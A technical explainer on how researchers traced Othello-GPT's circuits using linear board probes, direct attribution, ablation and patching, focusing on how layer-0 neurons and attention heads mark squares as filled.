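# How Othello-GPT updates its board and finds legal moves: circuits traced with linear board features

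## The game, the model and its linear board directions

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, that predicts the next move in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it to test whether a network trained only on sequences learns surface statistics or builds an internal model of the process that generates them. The training data consisted of lists of moves, with no picture of the board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours. After training, the moves it predicted were almost always legal, and the researchers could recover the state of the whole board from its internal activations.

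The model has since become a common test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out, from a trained network's weights and activations, which algorithm it runs. Othello has exact rules, so a researcher can check any guess about the network against the true board. The network also represents the board in a simple form midway through its computation, as a set of directions in the activations. Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, described this as a checkpoint that splits the problem into two halves that can be studied separately. In the first, parts of the network compute the board from the moves, and in the second, other parts compute the legal moves from the board.

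### The rules and the board

Two players, Black and White, share an 8-by-8 board and a stock of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs stand in the centre at the start, and Black moves first. With rows lettered A to H from the top and columns numbered 1 to 8 from the left, the middle of the board looks like this:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | empty | empty | empty | empty |
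| **D** | empty | white | black | empty |
| **E** | empty | black | white | empty |
| **F** | empty | empty | empty | empty |

A move puts a disc on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The move flips all the opposing discs on every such line to the mover's colour. Black can open with F5, for instance, because the white disc on E5 then lies between F5 and the black disc on D5.

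Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player who cannot turn over at least one disc forfeits the turn, and a player who can move may not pass. A move turns over discs only on lines through the newly placed disc, so a disc that has just changed colour does not capture others. The game ends when neither player can move, after at most 60 moves.

A single move can change squares on the far side of the board. Suppose Black holds A1 and White holds A2 to A7. A black disc on A8 turns all six white discs black, and it may also capture discs down column 8 and along the diagonal from A8. A disc near the centre can change colour many times in a game, each time because of a move elsewhere on its row, column or diagonals. Whether a square is empty is much simpler to determine, since an occupied square never becomes empty again.

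Tournament notation uses letters for columns, but in the paper by Li and colleagues letters mark rows (C4 lies below B4), and most later work on the model keeps to this. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, number columns from 1, as in the diagram above. Nanda's post and some of the blog posts that followed it number them from 0, so C0 in those posts is C1 in the diagram.

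### A transformer trained on random games

Each of the 60 playable squares has its own token, the unit of the model's input. The four centre squares have no token because nobody can play there. The token F5 means only that somebody placed a disc on F5. The disc's colour follows from the order of play.

Li and colleagues generated 20 million training games with a program that picked legal moves at random. The model was trained to predict the next move at each point in a game, not to win. Since every legal move was equally likely, the best possible prediction spreads the probability equally over all of them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the model learned to do this. In the games that Nanda looked at, the logarithm of the probability was close to −2 for legal moves and around −11 for illegal ones, so a legal move was roughly 8,000 times as likely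 as an illegal one. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, but work on the model's circuits has mostly used the version trained on random play, and "Othello-GPT" normally means that one.

Othello-GPT's top choice was illegal in 0.01% of cases on games it had not seen, against 93.29% for the same network before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. That copy's top choice was still illegal in just 0.02% of cases.

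Checking only whether the model's top choice is legal is a lenient test, though, because the model needs to get just one move right and can pick the safest. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that even a transformer with one layer and one attention head plays legally about 95% of the time. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used a stricter measure, the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. Over 1,000 games, this total stayed low but grew as the game went on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

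Othello-GPT has 25.3 million parameters and eight layers, which count from 0 to 7. At each position it keeps a running vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. This vector starts out as the sum of a learned vector for the move just played and a learned vector for the place in the sequence. Each layer then adds to it in two steps, which Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write in essentially this form:

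x_mid = x + Att₁(x) + … + Att₈(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The eight Att terms are attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, applies a linear map to their residual streams, and adds the weighted average of the results to the current residual stream. Only heads move information between positions, and they move it only forwards in the game.

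Each layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) has 2,048 neurons and works within a single position. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes the sum through a smooth switch-like function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. L5N1393 means neuron 1393 of layer 5. After layer 7, a final linear map called the unembedding turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, per possible move. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

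Li and colleagues trained the model with dropout, which switches off random parts of the activations at each training step. Nanda points out that this pushes a network towards redundancy, with backup components that can compensate when another is switched off. If removing a component does no damage, that is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't normally use it than it would be in a model trained without dropout.

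### Why the model cannot replay the game

Othello-GPT processes all positions in the move sequence in parallel, one layer at a time, so a head in layer 3 can use only what layers 0 to 2 have written at earlier positions. The model therefore cannot track the board with the loop a programmer would write, which applies each move to the stored board and saves the result for the next move.

If the board after move 20 were complete in the residual stream at the end of layer 4, the model could use it to compute the board after move 21 in layer 5 at the earliest. It could then compute the board after move 22 in layer 6 and the board after move 23 in layer 7, but no layer would be left for move 24. Nanda and colleagues say that replaying a whole game this way would take 60 layers, one for each move.

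This makes the task harder than it looks. To tell which discs a move captures, the network needs the colours of the discs around it, and those colours depend on earlier captures. The board at one position is finished too late for most later positions to use, so they rely on the list of moves and the partial results that lower layers have left at earlier positions. Nanda found the board essentially complete by layer 4, so the network has about five layers to work out the board after every move of the game simultaneously.

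### Linear probes and the 75% ceiling

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to see whether some fact is present there. For one square of the board, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wx)

where x is the residual stream and W holds three rows of 512 numbers, one row for each possible state of the square. Each row is a direction in the residual stream. The larger the dot product of x with that row, the more probability the probe gives to that state. Doing this for 64 squares with three states each yields 192 board directions.

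Only two of the three directions per square carry independent information, because adding the same vector to all three rows leaves the softmax unchanged. Nanda therefore reduced them to one direction that separates the two players' discs and one that separates empty squares from filled ones. The 64 squares together have 128 directions, which take up a quarter of the 512 available dimensions if none of them overlap.

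The main advantage of a linear probe is its simplicity. It only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it has very little capacity to work out the board itself. A more powerful probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from them, so its success would reveal little about the network.

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify each square as BLACK, WHITE or EMPTY, and the error rates never fell below 20%. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model stores the board in an essentially non-linear form. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to classify a disc as MINE if it belongs to the player about to move and YOURS if it belongs to the opponent, instead of classifying it by colour. They trained a separate probe for each layer and tested the probes on 1,000 held-out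 games. The percentages below are the share of squares that each probe classified correctly.

| Residual stream | Linear colour probe | Non-linear colour probe | Linear MINE/YOURS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| x¹ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| x² | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| x³ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| x⁴ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| x⁵ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| x⁶ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
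| x⁷ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The linear colour probes of Nanda and colleagues reach only about 75% accuracy, which suggests that they detect whether a square is filled but not the colour of its disc. According to Li and colleagues, always answering EMPTY is right 52.95% of the time. A probe that identified every empty square and picked each disc's colour at random would also get half of the remaining 47% right, for a total of about 76%.

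The first row needs a correction. In the paper's notation, x⁰ is the residual stream before layer 0, which contains only one move and its place in the sequence. The two colour probes' scores are consistent with this, since they barely exceed the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got by guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game. No probe could get 90% of squares right from this information alone.

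Hazineh and colleagues trained their own eight-layer copy and measured 90.8% for MINE and YOURS after the first layer, 94.8% after the second and 97.1% after the third. These figures nearly match the last column of the table, so that column most likely begins one step later than the other two, after layer 0. Even if it is shifted down by one row, the linear MINE/YOURS probe still beats the non-linear colour probe after every layer the two columns share.

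Accuracy averaged over all 64 squares can make a probe look better than it is, because empty squares are easy to classify. A probe with 90.9% accuracy gets about six squares wrong per board, and most of those mistakes are probably on squares with discs. If it recognised every empty square, it would identify the right owner for roughly four discs in five. At 99.6% accuracy, a probe makes about one mistake in every four boards.

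### Why every turn swaps the labels

Two consecutive positions illustrate the new labels. Black opens with F5 and flips the disc on E5. White answers with D6 and flips the disc on D5. VogClub, a games site, uses the same two moves to explain the rules.

| Square | Colour after F5 | Label (White to move) | Colour after D6 | Label (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | white | MINE | white | YOURS |
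| D5 | black | YOURS | white | YOURS |
| D6 | none | EMPTY | white | YOURS |
| E4 | black | YOURS | black | MINE |
| E5 | black | YOURS | black | MINE |
| F5 | black | YOURS | black | MINE |

The discs on D4, E4, E5 and F5 did not flip, but all four labels changed because the player about to move changed. D5 kept its label because its disc went from black to white as the turn passed from White to Black, and the two changes cancel out. A disc captured by the last move is therefore always YOURS, both before and after the capture.

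Suppose a residual stream stores a square's MINE/YOURS label along one direction and whose turn it is along another. Let m be +1 for MINE and −1 for YOURS, and let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc on the square is black exactly when m and s have the same sign.

A linear probe on these two numbers computes a·s + b·m + k, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The black cases are (s, m) = (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). Their scores add up to 2k, so k has to be positive. The white cases are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Their scores also add up to 2k, so k has to be negative. Since k can't be both, no linear colour probe on such a residual stream can classify all four cases correctly, even though s and m together determine the colour.

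This is the XOR problem, which a single hidden layer can solve. Nanda suspects that the non-linear probes of Li and colleagues solved it by computing a disc's colour from whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to the player to move. If so, the probes found something real about the model, and they had to be non-linear because they were trained to predict colour.

If this explanation is right, a linear colour probe should work when the same player is to move in every position, since s is then constant. Nanda trained one probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move, and both were nearly perfect. Each probe also worked fairly well on the other player's positions once its output was reversed, though somewhat worse in the corners, and the two probes' directions were nearly the negatives of each other. The test was a little easier than a full game because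 it skipped the first and last five moves and left out games with a forfeited turn, in which the players stop alternating.

The idea of labelling pieces MINE and YOURS instead of by colour came from a single neuron, L5N1393. It seemed to fire when D1 was white and E2 black on odd moves, and when D1 was black and E2 white on even moves (with columns counted from 0). The new labels reduce these two cases to one condition, that D1 is YOURS and E2 is MINE.

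The rules of Othello treat both players alike. If every disc on the board changed colour, Black's legal moves would become White's. A network that labels discs as "mine" or "yours" can therefore use the same neurons to find legal moves for either side, whereas one that labelled them by colour would need two sets of neurons or some way of switching between sides. Hazineh and colleagues similarly call "mine" and "yours" the more natural choice for a model that plays both sides in alternation. People watching a game see black and white discs, which probably explains why the first probes looked for colours.

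### What a board direction stands for

The 192 directions also share much of their structure. Lee and colleagues, who write CURRENT and OPPONENT for MINE and YOURS, trained a probe that builds every direction from shared, learned parts: a vector r for each square, a vector f for each of the three states, and a linear map that turns the residual stream into a matrix B. The score for a square and a state is rᵀBf. With 52 numbers in each r and two in each f, this probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probes.

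Representing each state took at least two numbers. When Lee and colleagues plotted the three state vectors, one axis separated EMPTY from filled squares and the other separated the two players. Nanda had constructed the same two contrasts by hand, and here they hold for the whole board at once.

A high probe score doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the probe's direction. Researchers have to intervene to test that, and pushing the residual stream along these directions does change which moves the model predicts. The exact angle of each direction is also somewhat uncertain, because training a probe picks up any information that improves its predictions. A corner can fill only after one of its neighbours has, so a probe for an empty corner may rely partly on the state of the squares next to it. Nanda raised this as an open problem in 2023 and estimated that a probe could work perfectly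 well with a cosine similarity of only 0.7 to the direction the model uses.

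## Tracing a board feature back to the layers that wrote it

Researchers can also use board directions to find which parts of the network wrote a given fact about the board, because the residual stream at any layer is the sum of everything written to it up to that point. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) based its analysis of small transformers on this property.

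As Nanda and colleagues point out, a linear probe's score therefore splits exactly into one share per component, a method called direct attribution. Researchers had mostly applied it to a model's output, to see which components raised the logit of a particular next token. By replacing the unembedding with a board direction, they can use the same method to trace the state of a square partway through the network.

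### Splitting a probe's score

Let p be a board direction and e the vector that the residual stream starts with. The projection of the stream on p after layer L, meaning the dot product of the two vectors, is

p·x = p·e + Σ (p·Att_l + p·MLP_l), summed over layers l = 0 to L

Each term is one component's share of the score. A positive share pushes the score up and a negative one pushes it down.

An attention layer's share is the sum of its eight heads' shares, and each head's share splits further by the position that the head copied from. At position i, a head gives each position j up to i an attention weight A_ij. It multiplies the residual stream x_j (rescaled in a way described below) by a value matrix W_V, which shortens the vector, and then by an output matrix W_O, which restores it to 512 numbers. The share that reaches p from position j is

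A_ij × (p · W_O W_V x_j)

This formula can show which earlier move a head used to fill in a square. Since x_j is itself a sum, each share can be divided again among the components that wrote to position j. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a smaller Othello model that they trained without dropout. They treated the attention weights as constants, so this split explains what a head copied but not why it attended to that position.

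For a single MLP neuron with activation a and output weights w_out, the share is

a × (p · w_out)

The second factor depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same in every game. If it is zero, the neuron cannot write to p directly, however strongly it fires.

None of this works exactly for the non-linear probes of Li and colleagues. Their hidden units apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so each component's effect on a unit's output depends on what the other components wrote. Suppose one component contributes +3 to a hidden unit's input and another contributes −2. The unit outputs 1. On their own, the components would produce outputs of 3 and 0, which don't add up to 1. Removing the first lowers the output by 1 and removing the second raises it by 2, and those effects don't add up to 1 either.

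He and colleagues ran into the same obstacle when tracing a feature back through an MLP layer. They worked around it by treating part of each neuron's activation function as a constant, which makes the layer linear for a given input. They checked this method against removing the input features one at a time. For 180 MLP features, the two methods' lists of the five most important inputs had an average overlap of 0.68, where 1 would mean identical lists.

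### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and three components have written to it. Let p = (1, 0) be one board direction and q = (0, 1) another. The last column replaces q with r = (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1 but is not at right angles to p.

| Component | Vector written | Share on p | Share on q | Share on r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
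| Head B | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| MLP | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Total | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 4.8 |

Every column adds up exactly, including the last. Head A supplies three quarters of the score on p, and Head B works against it.

Reading the shares on p and r side by side counts part of the vector twice, because the two directions overlap. Head A wrote only along p, yet it also gets a share of 1.8 on r. The squares of the totals on p and q add up to 16 + 9 = 25, the squared length of the whole vector, while those on p and r add up to about 39.

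One way to avoid the double counting is to write each vector as a weighted sum of p and r. Head A's vector is then 3p, and Head B's is −2.5p + 2.5r. However, a later neuron with input weights p or r would receive the dot products in the table, which include the overlap between p and r, rather than these coefficients.

Overlap between board directions can also be real. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda notes that it is hard to tell whether two directions overlap because the overlap is useful to the model or because the model has packed many features into too few dimensions. For example, the EMPTY directions overlap with the unembedding, which may be useful because only empty squares can be legal moves.

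### Two directions for each square

Nanda built the two directions for each square from the probe's three weight vectors, w_MINE, w_YOURS and w_EMPTY, and scaled each direction to length 1:

colour = w_MINE − w_YOURS

empty = w_EMPTY − ½ (w_MINE + w_YOURS)

Nanda's probe used black and white with Black to move, which is equivalent. The first formula follows from the softmax. Before scaling, the projection on the colour direction is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of MINE to the probability of YOURS.

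The second formula has no such justification. Nanda wrote that it "isn't that principled" but seemed to work, and later called it janky. It is hard to turn a three-way classifier into a yes-or-no question with a single direction. The probe's log-odds that a square is empty are the EMPTY score minus log(exp(MINE score) + exp(YOURS score)), which is not linear. Nanda's formula replaces the log term with the average of the MINE and YOURS scores. Suppose the scores are 4 for MINE, −4 for YOURS and 2 for EMPTY. The average of the first two is 0, so the empty direction gives +2 in favour of an empty square, although the probe assigns MINE a probability of 88%.

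The choice still has some support, because Lee and colleagues' approach gives the same direction. They subtract the average of the three vectors from each one before comparing directions, which leaves the probe's predictions unchanged. The three vectors then add up to zero, so Nanda's formula reduces to 1.5 times the EMPTY vector.

Whichever pair of directions a researcher chooses, the pair spans the same plane. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested whether the model also stores a square's state outside that plane. The researchers trained a probe on the residual stream after layer 5, deleted everything in the probe's plane and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they describe as chance. That figure is a little odd, since always guessing the most common state should do better on ordinary games. Still, the large drop suggests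 that the model has no second linear copy of the board there, despite the redundancy that dropout encourages.

### Reading a neuron's weights

Board directions also help show what a neuron responds to. If a neuron's input weights point along the colour direction for D2, the neuron is more likely to fire when D2 is MINE, and if they point the opposite way, it is more likely to fire when D2 is YOURS. A researcher can compute the cosine similarity between the input weights and every board direction, then plot the results on a board. The plot needs both directions for each square, because a value near zero on the colour direction could mean that the neuron responds to an empty square or that it ignores the square.

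For L5N1393, this method recovered the two conditions on D1 and E2 and added a third, C0 EMPTY (columns are counted from 0), which together make C0 a legal move. Nanda did not make the directions orthogonal, so some of the similarities may be double counted. As a check, Nanda measured how much of the neuron's input the board directions explain and got 64%. The directions span about a quarter of the residual stream's dimensions, so a random vector would have about 25% of its squared length in their span. If the 64% is also a share of squared length, the neuron depends on the board far more than chance would predict, but the other 36% of its input is still unexplained.

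A neuron's output weights can be read in the same way to see what it writes. Some layer 3 neurons looked very clear on this test, although their output weights had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with a colour direction. That direction accounts for only about 9% of the weights' squared length, so the rest could serve other functions.

### Where direct attribution goes wrong

The model applies layer normalisation to the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer reads it, and again before the unembedding. It subtracts the mean of the stream's 512 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The standard deviation depends on everything in the stream, so one component can change how strongly later layers receive another component's output.

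The example above shows the effect if we divide by the vector's length instead of the standard deviation. The full vector (4, 3) has length 5, so a later layer receives (0.8, 0.6). Without Head A, the vector is (1, 3), and the later layer receives about (0.32, 0.95). Removing Head A raises the reading on q by more than half, even though Head A wrote nothing along q.

Researchers usually handle this by holding the standard deviation at its value from the original run. The shares then add up again, but they no longer exactly match the effect of removing a component. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They subtracted each attention head's output from the final residual stream and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct attribution. On average, the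 two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. The error disappeared in a version they had retrained to work without layer normalisation.

The size of this error may be different in Othello-GPT. A probe trained on the residual stream before normalisation avoids the error in its own score, but the error remains when estimating what later layers receive. Comparing positions also needs some care, because Nanda found that the residual stream vector at the first move is about 20 times as long as at any other move.

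Direct attribution also misses components that work through others. For example, a head in layer 1 might copy a disc's colour in a form that no board direction picks up, and an MLP layer might later convert it into MINE. The MLP layer would get all the credit, even though it relied on the head. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a related bias towards late layers in attributing a transformer's predictions. The later half of the network received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing the 16 highest-ranked components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

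Direct attribution can also credit a component for output that later components erase. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer language model in which six heads in the third layer mostly erased the output of a head in the first. Direct attribution still showed the first-layer head strongly favouring certain words. Its apparent contribution stayed the same when the researchers fed it unrelated text, so it could not have been using the context to choose those words. Something similar could happen in Othello-GPT when a square changes hands several times, if one component writes an outdated colour and another cancels it. A large share on a board direction should therefore be read together with the negative shares on the same direction.

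All of this assumes that the probe found the right direction. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Othello-GPT's probes with a baseline that uses where discs were placed but ignores every flip. The linear probe for black and white, at its usual 75% accuracy, did no better than this baseline, so tracing its score back through the network would mostly lead to the components that record where discs were placed. The probe for MINE and YOURS reached 98.6% against a baseline of 80%, though correlated facts may still account for a little of its accuracy.

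### Checking with ablation and patching

To find out whether a component matters, researchers have to change its output and measure the effect on something such as a move's logit or a probe's score for a square. Ablation replaces the output with zeros, its average over many games or its value from another game. The later layers then run on the altered residual stream, so the result includes indirect effects. To isolate the direct effect, researchers can instead hold everything in between fixed and rerun only the part of the network that takes the component's output as input.

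Ablation may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal play, and any drop in performance might come from that. Researchers therefore often replace activations with their averages rather than with zeros, and a control is also useful. For example, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* removed neurons linked to one line of discs that makes a square legal, then tested whether the model also got worse when a different line made the same square legal.

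Activation patching makes a narrower change. It requires two inputs that differ in one relevant detail. The researcher runs the model on both, saves the activations, and then reruns one input with a single activation copied in from the other. If the clean input is the original and the corrupted input is the altered one, the fraction of the difference that a patch restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

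where each term is the logit or probe score in that run.

Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and changed the last one from H0 to G0, which made C0 illegal. Copying the activation of neuron L5N1393 from the original game into the altered one restored 75% of the difference in C0's logit. This effect was much larger than the neuron's direct attribution. The patch also changed the activity of neurons in layers 6 and 7, so part of the effect was indirect.

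Nanda also patched in the opposite direction, copying activations from the altered game into the original. No single neuron was necessary, even though one neuron could carry most of the information needed to make C0 legal. Nanda attributed this partly to the small size of individual neurons and partly to dropout.

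## How the model knows which squares are empty

A square is empty exactly when its token has not yet appeared in the list of moves. The order of the moves and who made them don't matter, so the model can work out which squares are empty without the delay that makes disc colours hard to track. Each position's token is in the residual stream before layer 0, and one attention layer can attend to all the tokens so far.

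Nanda and colleagues describe the way the model tracks empty squares as a broadcast. When a player puts a disc on A4, the residual stream at that move's position in the sequence starts with the embedding of A4, the learned vector for that token. At later positions, layer-0 heads attend back to the move and add a transformed copy of the embedding to the current residual stream. The copy points away from the EMPTY direction for A4, which lowers the square's EMPTY score. The heads don't add this copy if nobody has played on A4.

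### What a head would write about a move

This idea can be tested on the trained weights alone, without running a game. For a move m and a layer-0 head h, Nanda and colleagues computed

PLAYED_h(m) = W_O W_V Emb(m)

where Emb(m) is the token's embedding and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. Leaving aside layer normalisation and the vector for the place in the sequence, this is what the head would write if it put all its attention on that move. They compared it with the EMPTY direction for the same square, took the maximum cosine similarity over the eight heads, and averaged the result over the 60 playable squares. The average was −0.862.

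A similarity of −1 would mean exactly opposite directions, while two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value. A similarity of −0.862 means that about three quarters of the squared length of the head's output lies along the EMPTY direction. The other quarter could carry other information about the move.

The maximum in this measure is a little confusing because Nanda and colleagues were looking for strongly negative values, and the maximum of several negative numbers is the one closest to zero. If the eight heads had similarities between −0.95 and −0.80 for some square, the maximum would be −0.80. Taken literally, −0.862 describes the worst-matching head for each square, and the other seven match at least as well. If the researchers instead picked the value furthest from zero, it describes the best-matching head, and the others could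 be much weaker. Nanda and colleagues do not discuss this choice.

Jennifer Lin's note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* (2024) gives some support to the literal reading. For each layer-0 head, Lin took what the head would copy from each move and projected it onto a square's EMPTY direction. For all eight heads, the projection spiked at the move that filled the square. This shows that the signal isn't confined to one or two heads, though it doesn't give the cosine similarity.

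### Before and after the first attention layer

The weights show what a head would write about a move, but not whether the head attends to that move during a game. Nanda and colleagues therefore also probed the activations in 1,000 test games, only for whether each square was empty. Accuracy was 76.8% before the layer-0 heads and 98.9% between those heads and the layer-0 MLP.

A probe can reach the first figure without seeing the earlier moves, even though the residual stream contains only one move and its place in the sequence. That place indicates how many discs are on the board, and squares near the centre tend to fill long before the corners, so the probe can guess well. The second figure corresponds to about seven mistakes in every ten boards. The heads are the only components that run between the two measurements, so they must supply nearly all of the missing information.

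To find out which heads signal whether a square is empty, Nanda and colleagues built 4,569 pairs of partial games for the square A4. The clean game in each pair included the move A4, and the corrupted game replaced it with a different move that kept the whole sequence legal. They projected each layer-0 head's output onto the EMPTY direction for A4, converted the result into a probability with a softmax, and compared the two games. A head that carries the signal should give A4 a lower probability of being empty in the clean game.

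Some heads attend only to one player's moves, so the heads that carried the information about A4 depended on who had played there. With heads numbered from 1, the paper lists heads 4 and 7 for MY moves and heads 1, 3 and 8 for YOUR moves. The softmax makes heads easy to compare, but it doesn't measure each head's share of the final EMPTY score, because the probe normally reads the whole residual stream rather than a single head's output.

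To test whether later layers use the EMPTY direction, Nanda and colleagues "erased" discs in 1,000 test positions by adding a square's EMPTY direction to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting missing and wrongly included moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.73 to 0.02. The later layers evidently treat the erased square as empty, both as a possible move and as a gap in the lines that run through it.

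### Following B3 through one game

Lin's note traces the same circuit down to single neurons and heads. It uses 50 test games and the EMPTY directions from *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Games, moves and heads are all numbered from 0, so move 29 is the thirtieth. "Head 0.2" means head 2 of layer 0. In game 0, a player fills B3 at move 29.

| Move | Time since B3 | Main layer-0 component marking B3 as filled | Where its signal comes from |
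|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | just played | neuron L0N1442 | the B3 token at move 29 |
| 30 | one move | head 0.2 | the B3 token at move 29 |
| 31 | two moves | head 0.3 | the B3 token at move 29 |
| 32 onwards | three or more | probably other layer-0 heads | not traced |

Lin looked for the earliest layer at which the projection on B3's EMPTY direction was large before move 29 and small afterwards. This was already more or less true after layer 0, although the boundary became sharper in later layers. Lin then split the layer-0 projection into its parts and found two mechanisms. The attention heads separated empty from filled quite well at every move except move 29 itself, where the signal came from the embedding, the MLP or both. Results for a second square, B5, which a player filled at move 10, gave clearer evidence of the MLP's role.

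### A neuron for each square

One neuron in the layer-0 MLP, L0N1442, made a large negative contribution to B3's EMPTY score at move 29 and at no other move. L0N1198 did the same for B5 at move 10.

Lin then searched for such a neuron for every move of game 0, picking the one with the most negative contribution to the EMPTY score of the square just filled. The neuron counted only if that contribution was more than 100 times the average size across the layer and it made no similarly large contribution at any other point in the game. Exactly one neuron per square met both conditions. Lin checked by hand that the same neurons matched the same squares in 20 games. For L0N1442, an online catalogue of neuron activations showed the same pattern in all 50 games.

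These neurons work without attention. Lin split the input to L0N1442 between the initial residual stream and the layer-0 heads, and found that almost all of it came from the initial residual stream. Within that stream, only the token embedding mattered, not the positional embedding. The other just-played neurons followed the same pattern, with no clear contribution from the heads. So when the token B3 arrives, its embedding aligns with the input weights of L0N1442, the neuron fires, and its output weights lower B3's EMPTY score.

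Mandal (2024) found part of this independently in *Ponderings on OthelloGPT*. Several layer-0 neurons each had output weights closely aligned with the EMPTY direction of a single square, and the model mostly distinguished empty squares from filled ones in layer 0. Lin's results suggest that neurons specialise by square and attention heads by how far back they attend, whereas Mandal had guessed that each square would have its own head.

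Lin traced contributions but did not ablate the neurons. The closest intervention, in Zhang's *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), was on a different model. Zhang trained a six-layer transformer on a 6-by-6 board and replaced its MLP layers with transcoders, which imitate an MLP using a large set of units that rarely fire. Some layer-0 units each fired only when a player had just filled one particular square. At a point in one game where the latest move was on square 32, Zhang swapped the activations of the units for squares 32 and 18. The probability of the one move that would have been legal only after a move on 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, and the probability of moves that were legal only after the real move fell from 12.7% to 0.2%.

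Zhang also found layer-0 units that do the opposite, staying on until a certain square fills. Switching off the unit for square 19 at every step kept the probability of playing there below 0.11% at steps 9 to 13, although the square was still empty. Both experiments come from a single game, so they show that such units can have a large effect, but not how reliably they do.

### Carrying the move forward

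At move 30, the latest token is no longer B3, so L0N1442 is inactive and the information has to come from an earlier position. Lin divided the attention layer's effect on B3's EMPTY score among the eight heads and found that most of it came from head 0.2.

Direct attribution splits the head's contribution by position. Each position's share is the head's attention to that earlier move multiplied by what the head would write about B3 after reading it. Head 0.2 attends mostly to the previous position, move 29. The amount it would write about B3 also spikes there, because the residual stream at that position contains the B3 token. The product is therefore large at move 29 and small elsewhere.

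Head 0.3 works in the same way as head 0.2, but its diagonal attention stripe is two steps back from the current move instead of one, so it takes over at move 31. Each head copies whatever token lies at its usual distance, without searching for B3, and that token determines which square's EMPTY score goes down. Consistent with this, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports that attention patterns hardly change from game to game, with an average variance of 0.0007 over 200 games.

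Lin checked by hand in 20 other games that head 0.2 was the main contributor one move later, and checked head 0.3 similarly in several games. Lin also found that the split into attention and content held at other moves in game 0 and in other test games.

### Moves further back

By move 50, nearly all the filled squares were filled more than two moves earlier. Lin conjectured how the model keeps track of these squares but did not trace the circuit. Heads 0.0 and 0.7 attend to all earlier moves at odd distances (one, three, five and so on), and head 0.6 attends to those at even distances. Since every layer-0 head would write the right signal after reading a move, these three could keep writing it for old moves for the rest of the game.

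The note's summary names head 0.5 instead of 0.6 for even distances, but the experiment on A4 suggests that this is a slip. Subtracting 1 from the head numbers of Nanda and colleagues turns their YOUR group into heads 0.0, 0.2 and 0.7, the same heads that Lin lists for odd distances, and their MY group into 0.3 and 0.6. The match also implies that MY here refers to the player who has just moved, unlike MINE on the board, which refers to the player about to move.

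There is good evidence for the broad conjecture, although nobody has traced these heads move by move. Heads that attended only one or two moves back could not produce the 98.9% accuracy found straight after layer-0 attention, because that figure covers squares filled at any point in the game. What each head contributes is still uncertain.

The remaining heads, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, also pass on information about earlier moves. Lin's companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes a neuron, L0N377, that fires when a player fills A4 while B4 is empty. A4 came before B4 in five of the 50 test games, and the neuron fired in exactly those five. When B4 came first, the three heads carried a strong negative signal from that move to the position of A4, which kept the neuron off. This signal runs along the neuron's input weights rather than B4's EMPTY direction, so it is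 a related use of the same broadcast.

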